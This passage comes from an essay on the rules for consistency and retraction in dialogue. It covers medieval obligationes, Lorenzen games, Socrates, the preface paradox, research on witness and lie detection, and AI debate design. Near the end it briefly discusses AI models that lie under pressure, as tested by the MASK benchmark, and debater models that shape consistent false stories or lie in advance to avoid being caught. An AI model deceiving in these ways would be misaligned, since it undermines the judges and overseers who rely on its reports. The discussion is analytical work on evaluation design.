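S therefore remains consistent after every answer, however long the opponent continues. A respondent who contradicts himself has made a mistake that the rules did not force on him, and *Richard Kilvington and the Theory of Obligations* (Read, 2015) concludes that Burley's rules rightly make him lose. The mistake is one of reasoning and does not show whether the respondent is honest.

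Statements about the game itself need more care. One of Burley's puzzles has the positum "Nothing is posited to you". The opponent then proposes "Everything that follows from the positum must be granted", which sounds like one of the rules, and "Something follows from the positum". If the respondent grants both, he seems bound to grant that something was posited, which contradicts the positum. Burley's solution was to deny the first proposal. The actual rule is only that if something follows from the positum, the respondent must grant it, which leaves open whether there is a positum at all.

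The order of the questions also matters. If the opponent had begun with "You are a bishop", the respondent would have denied it as irrelevant and false. He would then have had to deny "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it conflicts with being in Rome and not being a bishop. Both answers are reversed, although the positum and the facts are the same. An answer can also change within a single exchange, since a statement that the respondent first doubted may later follow from his other answers, but he never has to deny what he has granted.

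### Kilvington: answer as if the positum were true

Richard Kilvington, who wrote a collection of logical puzzles at Oxford in the mid-1320s, objected to the power this gives the questioner. In one of his puzzles, you do not know whether the king is seated. The starting assumption is that if he is seated, you know it, and if he is not, you know that too. It follows that you know either that he is seated or that he is not.

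The opponent now says "You know that the king is not seated". You deny this as irrelevant and false, so you must grant that you know he is seated. If the opponent had first said "You know that the king is seated", you would have denied that and had to grant that you know he is not, so the opponent can obtain either conclusion by choosing which statement to make first.

Kilvington proposed that the respondent should answer supposedly irrelevant statements according to what would be the case if the positum were true. If you were in Rome, you would still not be a bishop. Both halves of "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop" would then be false, so you should deny it, and the trick fails at step 1. In the case of the king, you should doubt both statements about what you know. Read stresses how odd this is, because you know that you do not know where the king is. Kilvington's point was that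 a respondent may have to express doubt without being in doubt, just as he may have to grant a statement he knows is false.

Under Kilvington's method, the order of questions does not affect the answers and the respondent does not have to grant arbitrary falsehoods, but someone must decide what would have been true. That is easy in the bishop example, since travelling to Rome does not change anyone's office. It is harder to say what the crew would have done that evening if the ferry had not sailed, and two reasonable judges could disagree. Under Burley's rules, a judge needs only the earlier answers, some logic and the commonly known facts. In a real contest, Kilvington's method would also help a liar, since it would entitle him to describe the world as it would be if his lie were true.

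An anonymous treatise, probably from the 1330s, developed a similar idea into a full set of rules, but later authors did not take it up. William Heytesbury, another Oxford logician, explicitly rejected Kilvington's treatment of irrelevant statements. Modern scholars disagree about what Kilvington intended. Uckelman classes his approach as a variant of Burley's. Read, following the historian Angel d'Ors, argues that Kilvington set the game's rules aside because they did not suit his puzzles, and was not trying to reform the game.

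### Swyneshed: only the positum counts

Roger Swyneshed, writing between 1330 and 1335, kept most of Burley's rules but changed the meaning of "relevant". Under his definition, a statement is relevant only if it follows from the positum alone or is incompatible with it, regardless of earlier answers. The respondent answers every other statement according to the facts.

The three approaches give different answers in the bishop example:

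| | Burley | Kilvington | Swyneshed |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are in Rome | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Grant | Deny | Grant |
| You are a bishop | Grant | Deny | Deny |
| Are the answers consistent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the order of questions matter? | Yes | No | No |

Swyneshed's respondent has said that he is in Rome, that he is either not in Rome or a bishop, and that he is not a bishop. Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. Swyneshed openly accepted contradictory sets of three or more statements like these. If the opponent put forward "You are not in Rome" by itself, the respondent would have to deny it because it is incompatible with the positum. He would then have granted an "or" statement and denied both of its halves.

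The same thing happens with "and". In an example from Robert Fland, a later follower of Swyneshed, the positum is "Every man is running". The respondent grants this, and also grants "You are a man" because it is true. But he denies "Every man is running and you are a man", which is false and does not follow from the positum alone.

Read argues that this is less scandalous than it looks, because Swyneshed was describing what a respondent should grant and deny, and a respondent often has to grant falsehoods. He did not think that an "and" statement could be false when both halves were true. The respondent's answers can be seen as two sets, one for what the positum settles and one for the facts. Each set is consistent, and the conflict appears only when the two are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious about this defence, because Swyneshed allowed the contradictions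 but never mentioned two separate sets.

His change prevents the bishop trick and ensures that an answer changes only when the facts do. However, the opponent can no longer build an argument from several concessions. Under Swyneshed's rules, the earlier witness who said the suspect was at home with her could grant all the prosecutor's points about students and the summer holiday and still deny that she was away.

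Uckelman similarly objects that if earlier answers never affect later ones, the opponent could write out all his statements, hand over the list and leave. She compares Burley's game to an oral examination, in which the examiner takes account of what the student has already said, and Swyneshed's to a written test. Both versions had supporters for decades, but most surviving treatises reject Swyneshed's changes, and Burley's approach had become mainstream by the end of the fourteenth century.

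### The dispute over the purpose of the game

*Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) gives an influential account of the players' aims. The respondent loses if he grants a contradictory set of statements, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent until time runs out. This account fits Burley well, and it explains why there are two players and why the rules put logical relations ahead of truth.

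This account does not fit Swyneshed's rules, since a respondent can follow all of them and still finish with a contradictory set of answers. A defender of the account might count only the answers to relevant statements, which are always consistent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that under Swyneshed's rules these answers never go beyond what the positum already implies, so they do not build up a fuller description of a possible situation as Burley's do. Dutilh Novaes (2006) herself concluded that Swyneshed's version tests whether the respondent can recognise what follows from what, and is less interesting as a game than Burley's.

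Other scholars have proposed different purposes. In the early 1980s Paul Spade interpreted the obligationes of Burley, Kilvington and Swyneshed as reasoning about what would be the case if the positum were true. Uckelman (2015) recounts in *Sit verum obligationes and counterfactual reasoning* that Eleonore Stump argued against this interpretation for Burley and Swyneshed. The bishop example is hard to reconcile with Spade's view, since going to Rome would not make an Oxford logician a bishop. Uckelman objects that one person can do such reasoning alone, so Spade's view leaves the second player with nothing to do.

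Read thinks that obligationes were logic exercises for students. No record of an actual disputation survives, so he relies on the few texts that state a purpose. The anonymous treatise of the 1330s says that the art trains a respondent to notice what he has granted and denied, so that he does not grant two incompatible things. It adds that "it is important for a liar to have a good memory", so honest speakers and liars both need the skill that the exercise teaches. *Obligationes* (Dutilh Novaes and Uckelman, 2016) likewise describes the answers as guided above all by logical relations and not by truth. Burley's rules were therefore probably never meant for disputes about facts, though a designer might borrow them for that use.

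### Lorenzen's dialogue games

In the twentieth century Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz designed games in which the side defending the thesis may take basic facts only from the other side. The proponent states a thesis, and the opponent attacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the permitted attacks and defences, which depend on the form of the statement:

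| Statement | How the other player attacks it | How the speaker defends it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Chooses one half and asks for it | States that half |
| A or B | Asks for one of the halves | States whichever half he prefers |
| If A then B | States A | States B |
| Not A | States A | Has no defence, but may attack A |

*Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (Alama, 2013) gives a further rule that applies only to the proponent, who may assert a basic statement (one with no "and", "or", "if" or "not") only after the opponent has asserted it. Neither player may attack a basic statement. The proponent wins if he makes a move and the opponent has no reply.

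Suppose the thesis is "If the ferry sailed and the pump had failed, then the ferry sailed".

| Move | Player | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proponent | States the thesis |
| 1 | Opponent | Attacks it by stating "The ferry sailed and the pump had failed" |
| 2 | Proponent | Attacks move 1 by asking for its first half |
| 3 | Opponent | States "The ferry sailed" |
| 4 | Proponent | States "The ferry sailed", which defends the thesis against move 1 |

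At move 2 the proponent wants to say that the ferry sailed, but he may not do so until the opponent has said it as a separate statement. He therefore makes the opponent say it. After move 4 the opponent has no move left and loses.

A single win may only mean that the opponent played badly. A winning strategy is a plan that wins whatever the opponent does, and the proponent has one here because the opponent had only one available reply at each turn. The proponent contributed no facts of his own, so the same moves would have won even if the opponent had been lying about the ferry. The strategy therefore shows that the thesis is valid, meaning that it holds because of its form.

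The proponent cannot begin to defend "The ferry sailed" by itself, although it is true. Alama notes that no basic statement is valid in a game with this rule. The proponent also loses with "If the ferry sailed, then the pump had failed". The opponent states that the ferry sailed, and the proponent may not reply that the pump had failed, because the opponent never said so. Both statements are true in the invented story, but neither follows from the other. But Karl could always win with "If the ferry lay in harbour and the crew went home, then the ferry lay in harbour", although the ferry had sailed.

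Rules about changing an answer affect which claims a proponent can win. For example, a proponent might claim "The ferry sailed or it did not sail", and the opponent asks him to choose one half. He is not allowed to say that the ferry sailed until the opponent does, so he says that it did not. The opponent attacks this by stating "The ferry sailed". If the proponent may answer each attack only once and must answer the latest one first, he has no move left. If he may answer the opponent's first request again, he can now say "The ferry sailed" and win.

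Walter Felscher proved that under the stricter rules, a player has a winning strategy for exactly the statements valid in intuitionistic logic, which accepts "A or B" only when there is a way to establish one of the two. Dropping the two restrictions gives classical logic, in which "A or not A" always holds. Alama warns that other small changes, even well-motivated ones, can produce a strange collection of winnable statements. He asks which rules guarantee that a player who can always win with A and with "if A then B" can also always win with B. A debate meant to reward valid reasoning should have this property, but it has to be checked for each set of rules.

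### Why binding answers need true premises and sincere speakers

Suppose Karl has to defend "The ferry did not sail" under Burley's rules while Ruth puts statements to him. She first proposes that a ferry which does not sail stays in its berth, and he grants it. She then proposes that the berth was empty at seven that evening. Karl knows it was, but the statement now conflicts with his thesis and concession, so he must deny it. This is the correct answer in a medieval exercise, but in a dispute about what happened, the rules would be making him tell another lie.

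The denial helps Ruth if somebody photographed the harbour at seven. Karl had to answer, and he cannot now claim that the ferry might have been moored elsewhere, so the photograph counts against his thesis as well as his remark about the berth. Forcing a liar to answer makes him say more things that evidence could refute, and holding him to what he grants connects those statements to the main dispute. But if the judge has no photograph or other evidence to check, Karl can remain as consistent as the bishop in Rome.

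If Karl answered sincerely, the judge could catch him without a photograph. Under Swyneshed's rules, whether the berth was empty is irrelevant to the thesis taken alone, so Karl would have to answer from what he knows. He would grant that the berth was empty and that a ferry which does not sail stays in its berth, while still maintaining that the ferry did not sail. These answers conflict, so the judge would know that at least one was false. But Karl has a strong reason to lie about the berth, unlike a medieval respondent asked whether he was a bishop, for whom nothing depended on the answer.

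Ruth is sincere, but she has the time wrong. If she grants that the ferry left at six and then, on seeing the notice, that the harbour closed at a quarter to six, she must also grant, under Burley's rules, that the ferry left a closed harbour. She cannot take back "six", because a respondent may not deny what he has granted. The bishop trick would not work on her. She would not grant "The ferry did not leave at six or the captain was drunk" on the ground that the first half is true, because she thinks it is false. But once she is bound to her mistake, it affects her later answers as a posited falsehood would, because each true statement she grants may combine with it to imply another false one.

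## What a contradiction shows about truth and honesty

When a respondent in an obligatio contradicts himself, it shows that he has reasoned badly, but it shows nothing about Rome. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, drew a further conclusion from contradictions. He asked people what they really believed, led them to say things that conflicted with it, and concluded that the belief was false. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was justified. A judge who catches Ruth or Karl in a contradiction must likewise decide whether it shows that a particular claim is false, and also whether it is a sign of lying.

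### The Socratic elenchus

Scholars call Socrates' method the elenchus, from a Greek word that often means refutation. Gregory Vlastos started the modern debate about it in 1983. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of that debate, sets out the five steps he found in Plato's early dialogues:

1. The other person asserts a thesis p, which Socrates thinks is false.
2. Socrates gets him to agree to some further statements, such as q and r.
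3. Socrates argues from q and r but gives no argument for them.
4. The other person agrees that q and r together imply that p is false.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that p is false.

In the *Charmides*, for example, Charmides defines sound-mindedness as restraint. He then agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes is not. If both statements are true, sound-mindedness cannot be restraint, so he and Socrates reject the definition.

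Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds it surprising that Socrates usually insists on sincere answers, since a set of statements can be inconsistent whether or not anyone believes them. In the *Republic*, Socrates tells his partner, "don't answer contrary to your real opinion", and he gets angry when Protagoras offers to grant a point just because Socrates wishes it. According to Vlastos, Socrates insisted on sincerity because he was also testing whether the person was living as he should. Aristotle's contestant may defend someone else's opinion, so questioning him would not test how he lives.

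The difficulty is in step 5. Charmides could have kept his definition and decided that restraint is always fine. The argument shows only that p, q and r cannot all be true, and Socrates has given no reason to reject p instead of q or r. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. American prosecutors who charge a witness over two irreconcilable sworn statements stop at step 4, showing that the statements conflict without showing which one is false.

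Vlastos's solution was that Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its opposite, and that Socrates' own moral beliefs were consistent. Together these assumptions imply that all his moral beliefs were true, because a false one would have conflicted with others he held. Since Socrates accepted q and r, they must be true, and p must be false. If Charmides had given up r to save his definition, Socrates could have found other beliefs of his that conflicted with it. Socrates' evidence for both assumptions was his long experience of arguing with people.

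Critics replied that such experience could not support the first assumption. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith pointed out that the elenchus reveals only inconsistency, so no number of past debates could show Socrates which of his partners' beliefs were true. A consistent set of beliefs can also contain falsehoods, as in their example of "Socrates is married to Xanthippe" and "Socrates can fly". Ronald Polansky added that Socrates often uses premises that are not about morality, so even perfect moral beliefs would not guarantee his conclusions.

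Vlastos quickly conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, contains evidence for the first assumption. He now said that in the other dialogues Socrates chooses premises so reasonable that nobody will take them back to save the thesis. Richard Kraut had argued that Socrates needs nothing more, because every argument starts from premises it does not argue for.

Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, presents the main objection to this more modest view. Socrates requires only that the other person believe the premises and the thesis, so he has no ground for treating the premises as more credible. On Benson's reading, the contradiction refutes the speaker's claim to knowledge, because someone who knew the subject would have consistent beliefs about it. Benson counts 21 people in the dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None passes, and only seven come to accept that they are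 ignorant.

How much a judge can infer from a contradiction therefore depends on how credible she found each statement beforehand. In an invented example, a judge who hasn't yet noticed the conflict thinks p is 60% likely to be true, q 95% and r 90%, and treats them as independent. When she learns that they cannot all be true, her confidence in p falls to 18%, while q stays at about 90% and r falls to 79%, so Socrates' conclusion that p is false is reasonable. If she had given each statement 90%, each would fall to 63%, and she would still think p more likely true than false.

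Defenders of Socrates have suggested several reasons for trusting his premises more than the thesis. Polansky thinks they were widely accepted opinions or the opinions of the wise. Brickhouse and Smith suggest that they had survived many earlier arguments. Santana observes that both parties accept the premises while only one accepts the thesis. The commitment stores in an adversarial dialogue record this kind of agreement. After Ruth concedes that the harbour closed at a quarter to six, she and Karl are both committed to that claim, but only she says that the ferry left at six. The judge therefore has some reason to reject the departure time. Agreement is better evidence when it comes from the side it hurts, in this case Ruth's, because Karl would happily accept any falsehood that helped him.

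Ruth's other contradiction also contains the evidence needed to correct her. If the judge sets aside the time of departure, her 45-minute walk and her arrival at a quarter past six imply that she left the quay at half past five, when the ferry sailed. A judge who rejected everything she said would lose this evidence.

### The preface paradox

Socrates could treat inconsistency as a failing because his partners claimed to know what they were talking about. Careful people who make no such claim can also hold inconsistent beliefs. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, considers an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes, and writes in the preface, that this one contains some. Learning from experience has left him with beliefs that cannot all be true.

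The figures support him. If a book makes 100 claims, each has a 99% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, then the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The author should be almost sure of any given claim and should still bet that the book contains an error. The chance of a faultless book depends on its length and on his reliability:

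| Number of claims | Each 95% likely | Each 99% likely | Each 99.9% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

The chance that all 100 claims are true depends on whether their errors are independent. If all the claims came from one source that was either right about everything or wrong about everything, that chance would be 99%. If no two claims could be false together, it would be certain that exactly one was false. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, illustrates this second case with a die. Before looking, you can think of each number from one to six that you probably did not roll it, although you certainly rolled one of them.

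Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not. He saw the unwelcome result that the author would then have to change his beliefs without knowing which one to change. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and looked for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

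Littlejohn agrees, and imagines a visitors' book in which each friend writes an interesting fact and the last writes that one of the earlier entries is wrong. Refusing to believe the last friend would be dogmatic, picking a few earlier entries to doubt would be arbitrary, and believing nothing in the book would be too sceptical. Other philosophers still defend consistency, including Roger Clarke, who denies in *Preface Writers Are Consistent* (2017) that the paradox shows inconsistent beliefs to be rational. They disagree partly about what counts as believing something, which a designer can leave open if the rules deal only with commitments.

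Because of the paradox, a rule under which any inconsistency loses would punish speakers for admitting that they must have made a mistake. A speaker who makes 100 claims and admits that at least one must be wrong has contradicted himself on the record, while an equally fallible speaker who makes the same claims without the admission has not. Speakers could avoid the penalty by saying "I may be wrong somewhere", which is consistent with their claims, but they would need to know that the weaker wording is safe.

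The chance of a contradiction is lower than the 63% chance of an error, because a false claim may be consistent with all the others. The opponent has to find the error and draw out something that conflicts with it. If an opponent manages this for half of all errors (again an invented figure), an honest speaker who makes 100 claims at 99% reliability would have about a 39% chance of contradicting himself. With only ten claims, the chance would be about 5%. The rule therefore rewards people for saying little, although a judge usually learns more from a speaker who gives details.

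Makinson concludes in a later paper that joining separately acceptable conclusions into one statement is unreliable when each is uncertain. If an opponent may combine all 100 of a speaker's answers into a single proposition and ask him about it, the speaker must either assert something he should think is probably false or deny it and contradict himself. A designer can prevent this by letting an opponent combine only the few statements that an argument needs. Three claims that are each 99% likely have a 97% chance of all being true, so a conflict among three is much more surprising than one somewhere among 100.

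### What inconsistency shows about a witness's memory

These calculations assume a rate of error, but psychologists have measured how often real witnesses make mistakes and whether inconsistency reveals them. In *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony*, Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell (2009) described what they called the courtroom approach. This is the belief that memory only fades, so a detail that a witness first mentions late is probably wrong, and that new or contradictory details cast doubt on everything else the witness says. They expected instead that a witness who was wrong about a robber's hair could still be right about the car, because people remember the parts of a complex event largely independently.

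*Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) compared such beliefs with actual performance. The researchers showed 84 German police students a film of about two minutes in which a thief steals a wallet while an accomplice asks the victim for directions. The students described the film soon afterwards and again a week later, and the researchers checked every statement against a list of 685 details. 81 Dutch detectives, with an average of almost 20 years in the police, also watched the film and estimated how well the witnesses had done.

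| Type of detail | Actually correct | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Given in both interviews | 92% | 55% |
| Given only in the first | 86% | 38% |
| Given only in the second | 86% | 29% |
| Given in the second and contradicting the first | 40% | 25% |

New details were right more than twice as often as contradictions, but the detectives thought the two were about equally unreliable. Nearly half of the detectives explained their distrust by outside influence, such as media reports or conversations with other witnesses. The experiment largely excluded such influence, so it does not show that they are wrong to worry about it in real cases. Contradictions made up 3.4% of what witnesses said in the second interview, but detectives who had not yet taken a course on witness interviews guessed 19%, and those who had taken it guessed 30%.

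An earlier experiment by Gilbert and Fisher gave a similar result. According to *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, consistent details were 95% accurate, details that witnesses dropped 93%, new details 87% and contradictory details 49%. The figure for contradictions is low partly because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. CREST's guide *When does inconsistency matter* accordingly advises interviewers to identify the type of inconsistency before judging its importance.

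Lawyers usually want to go further and conclude that a witness who contradicts himself on one point is unreliable on others. The evidence for this is mixed. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) reports that the number of contradictions helped to predict a witness's overall accuracy, but that consistency on one aspect of the event did not predict accuracy on another. In the wallet experiment, witnesses with more contradictions were somewhat less accurate in the rest of their statements, with a correlation of −0.32. The number of new details was unrelated to overall accuracy.

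The correlation of −0.32 is not negligible, but the witnesses differed little in accuracy. The standard deviation of their accuracy in the second interview was 4.8 percentage points, so a witness whose number of contradictions was one standard deviation above average would be only about a point and a half less accurate in the rest of the statement. A contradictory detail was 46 points less accurate than the average detail. A contradiction should therefore make the judge doubt that detail a great deal, but the rest of the witness's testimony only slightly.

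Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, found a stronger relation using simpler material. In one experiment students looked at 60 pictures, and in another they walked around a table with 40 objects on it. They then listed what they remembered in two or three tests a few minutes apart. Students who were more inconsistent were also less accurate about the items they listed consistently. The correlation across both experiments was −0.55, or −0.25 without the most extreme participants. A student one standard deviation more inconsistent was, on average, about seven points less accurate by the first figure and at most about three points less accurate by the second.

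Stanley and Benjamin explain this by differences in how sure people need to be before they report a memory. Someone who reports vague memories makes more mistakes, and because vague memories come and go, she also gives a different list each time. If this is right, a judge could reduce the problem by telling witnesses not to guess. Stanley and Benjamin say that their finding needs confirmation with real events, and none of their participants had a reason to lie. They would distrust only witnesses who are unusually inconsistent, because almost everyone is inconsistent to some degree.

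### Whether liars contradict themselves more

Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed in 1999 that liars might be more consistent than honest people. A liar knows that inconsistency looks bad, so he repeats what he said before. An honest witness reconstructs the event from memory each time, forgetting some details and adding others. *Deception and Consistency over Repeated Interviews* calls this "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis probably the most prominent account of how consistency relates to truthfulness.

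Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003) compared ten pairs of people who told the truth about an alibi with ten pairs who had made one up. They questioned each person twice. The two members of a lying pair agreed with each other more than the members of a truthful pair did. Individually, liars and truth-tellers were equally consistent from one interview to the next, and truth-tellers added more new details. With only 20 pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in individual consistency.

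Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003) also asked 120 students to judge which pairs were lying, and the students did only modestly well. The reason they gave most often was consistency between partners, but neither this nor any other cue helped much in telling liars from honest people. Consistency could even mislead them, because the liars had prepared their stories together.

Even the direction of an effect can change between experiments. In *Repeated Interrogations* (2002), Granhag and Strömwall showed people a staged violent incident and interviewed them three times over 11 days. They examined four categories of information and found no direct contradictions. This time, the liars added more details in later interviews than the truth-tellers did. A judge who had learnt from one experiment how to interpret new details would have misjudged them in the other.

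Other researchers have made liars less consistent by asking unexpected questions. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij and colleagues sent some pairs of people to lunch at a restaurant and asked other pairs to pretend that they had gone. Liars could agree on what they ate, but they contradicted each other more often than honest pairs when the interviewer asked where the nearest diners had sat. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, had people describe a room in words in one interview and sketch it in another. Honest people stayed consistent whether or not the method changed, but liars were much less consistent when it did.

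Laboratory tasks with closely related questions produce the largest differences in consistency between honest people and liars. In *Cognitive Lie Detection* (2009), Walczyk and colleagues asked people about their lives and recent activities. The odds of a consistent answer were about ten times higher for honest people than for unprepared liars, and eight times higher than for liars who had rehearsed. But an automated series of short questions differs from a trial or a debate, and trained interviewers have generally found smaller differences.

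Hiding evidence can work much like hiding the purpose of a question. Hartwig and colleagues, in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), trained police recruits to withhold their evidence until the end, so that a guilty suspect could contradict it. Trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. In the ferry dispute, Karl's story would be easier to test if Ruth asked him about the berth before he knew she had a photograph of it. A rule that makes both sides disclose all evidence in advance would prevent this test, but it would also help an honest speaker correct her mistakes before the contest.

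### How far a contradiction should move the judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It compares how often liars contradict themselves with how often honest speakers do:

odds of lying after a contradiction = odds of lying before it × (share of liars who contradict themselves ÷ share of honest speakers who do).

Suppose that 30% of liars and 20% of honest speakers contradict themselves in a particular kind of dialogue. A contradiction then multiplies the odds that the speaker is lying by 1.5 (30% divided by 20%). A judge who started at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) moves to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1). The table gives other cases, and all its figures are invented.

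| Liars who contradict themselves | Honest speakers who do | Judge started at 50% | Judge started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 15% | 20% | 43% | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 56% |

The second row resembles the result for single liars in the alibi experiment, where a contradiction is not evidence either way about honesty. The third row shows that if rehearsed liars were more consistent than honest speakers, the judge should trust a speaker slightly more after a contradiction. The last row represents good unexpected questions. Even with these, a judge who initially thought lies were rare would be close to undecided after a contradiction.

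Several contradictions can still be weak evidence if they share a cause. Two independent contradictions with a ratio of 1.5 each would take the judge from 50% to 69%. But Ruth's one wrong time conflicts with both her walk home and the closing of the harbour, so the judge should count those two contradictions only once.

The same figures can be applied to a debate between a liar and an honest speaker in which a speaker loses if he alone contradicts himself. Like a rule on exposed falsehoods, this rule helps only if it favors the honest side more often than the judge would. With the rates in the first row, and if the two speakers' contradictions are independent, the liar alone contradicts himself in 24% of debates (0.3 × 0.8) and the honest speaker alone in 14% (0.2 × 0.7), so the honest speaker wins 63% of the debates the rule decides. He would win 90% of them with the rates in the last row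 but only 41% with those in the third, so the quality of the questioning matters more than the severity of the rule.

The arithmetic also leaves out fairness. Littlejohn describes a prison yard in which all but one of the prisoners attacked a guard. If the yard is large enough, any particular prisoner very likely took part, yet most philosophers who discuss such cases think it would be wrong to blame him on that basis alone. A letter from an eyewitness naming him could justify blame even if it made his guilt less probable. Calling Ruth a liar because most people who contradict themselves in such debates are liars would likewise be blaming her on statistics alone. The judge can use the statistic to decide how much to rely on what she says about the ferry, and look for evidence about Ruth herself before treating her as dishonest.

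### Consistency checks and honesty tests for AI

Researchers can easily ask an AI system thousands of related questions. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking the answers for contradictions when nobody can verify them directly. A person may be unable to tell who is winning a difficult chess position, but can tell that two versions of the same position should get the same evaluation. The researchers found that a strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations to some equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, though a record cannot get worse. A model that decided on bail granted it to one defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his history.

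Each failed consistency check proves that at least one answer was wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. As with Charmides, it does not show which one. Passing proves much less. A forecaster who gave every event and its opposite a 50% chance would pass a check that the two add up to 100%, but the forecasts would be useless.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader sells the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each party, which pays a dollar if that party wins. The trader takes in $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so she gains at least 20 cents whoever wins. Among the AI forecasters they tested, those with smaller violations tended to predict more accurately, so consistency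 is useful for comparing forecasters before the results come in. It may be less useful for comparing debaters, because rewarding consistency gives a lying debater a reason to make its story consistent, as the liars with the alibis did.

These checks test for errors and involve no motive to mislead. The MASK benchmark adds such a motive. A mismatch between a model's neutral answers and its answer under pressure is better evidence of lying than an ordinary contradiction, because the pressure likely caused the change. The researchers still had to rule out models that had no settled answer. A model that chose between yes and no by coin toss would give the same answer to three neutral questions a quarter of the time. In half of those cases it would give the opposite answer under pressure, so it would appear to lie one time in eight. Requiring the answers to two more questions to agree with the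 first three reduces this to one in 32.

The comparison is harder to make in a debate. When an opponent cross-examines earlier copies of a debater, those copies have already been assigned a side. If their answers agree, they show that the debater had a fixed meaning, but that meaning may have been a lie. A test of sincerity would need a copy that had not yet been assigned a side. If that copy repeatedly said that the ferry had sailed, and the debater then told the judge that it had not, the judge would have good evidence that the debater was arguing against its own belief. The belief could still be mistaken, and a model that expected its answers from before the assignment to count against it later might lie in those answers too.

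## Choosing between defeat, repair and withdrawal after a contradiction

When Ruth says that the ferry left at six and also grants that the harbour closed at a quarter to six, the judge knows that she has said something false. The rules must specify what happens next. She could lose at once, her opponent could make her repair the contradiction before she continues, or she could be allowed to withdraw statements at any time, perhaps with a penalty. The same choice arises when an opponent refutes an argument without catching the speaker in a contradiction.

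Under most rules, a speaker who withdraws the main claim loses. If Karl withdraws his claim that the ferry did not sail, for example, he has nothing left to defend. Krabbe treats a withdrawn thesis this way even in lenient kinds of dialogue, and Indian manuals counted abandoning one's thesis as a point of defeat. The rules differ on what happens when a speaker withdraws a statement made in support of the claim.

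### Losing for a change of argument

In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob proposes Bali. Their 2018 rule applies to arguments as well as answers. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter predicts fine skating weather because of the almanac, admits under questioning that the almanac may not be worth much, and points to weather reports instead. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, he would lose even if the reports were excellent.

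The rule exists because the result of a debate would be harder to interpret if debaters could take moves back after seeing the reply. All the possible arguments, objections and replies on a question form a tree far too large for a judge to read, and one debate follows one path through it. If both sides make the best available move at every turn, the result of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but one game between strong players is evidence of which moves were good.

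There is also a practical reason to make a debater lose for changing its answer. The debate is needed only during training, and users of the trained system need only its opening answer. If Alice could open with Alaska and switch to Hawaii without losing, training would give her little reason to think of Hawaii first, and a user who asked her for advice would hear "Alaska". Losing for the switch teaches her to open with Hawaii next time.

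Someone choosing a holiday today won't have a later debate in which to hear a better answer. Alice has thought of Hawaii, which may be better than either original answer, but under the rule Bob wins with Bali. To win, she would have to keep quiet about Hawaii and go on attacking Bob's claim about the passport service. In any contest between fallible speakers, the rule can lead them to withhold useful information from the judge. If a designer extended it to every contradiction, it would also defeat the speaker in the preface paradox, who admits that one of his many claims is probably wrong.

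Even a milder rule can discourage concessions. On the debating platform that Robinson and colleagues built, speakers may withdraw supporting statements, but they lose if they concede the opponent's initial claim or retract their own. If nobody does so within 40 turns, or 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw, so a speaker who never gives in cannot lose. The AI debaters also judged whether their own moves had lost them the debate. Robinson and colleagues warn that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn, which would distort the ranking. Readers preferred the arguments of all nine AI debaters to those of all 13 people, but a person came first in the ranking by wins and losses, and people took half of the top ten places. It is hard to tell how much of that reversal came from better arguments rather than a greater reluctance to concede.

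### Making the speaker repair the contradiction

Hamblin's demand that a player resolve a contradiction is gentler, because the player only has to withdraw one of the two statements. In Krabbe's illustration, a man says he never answers questions. His questioner asks whether that is his answer, and he says it is. He then has to admit that he has answered a question, and retreats to saying that he sometimes answers them.

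Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, set out a game in which a player may demand resolution in two situations:

- The other player's commitments are immediately inconsistent. He must withdraw one of the commitments that conflict.
- The other player challenges or withdraws something that his own commitments immediately imply. He must either accept it or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it.

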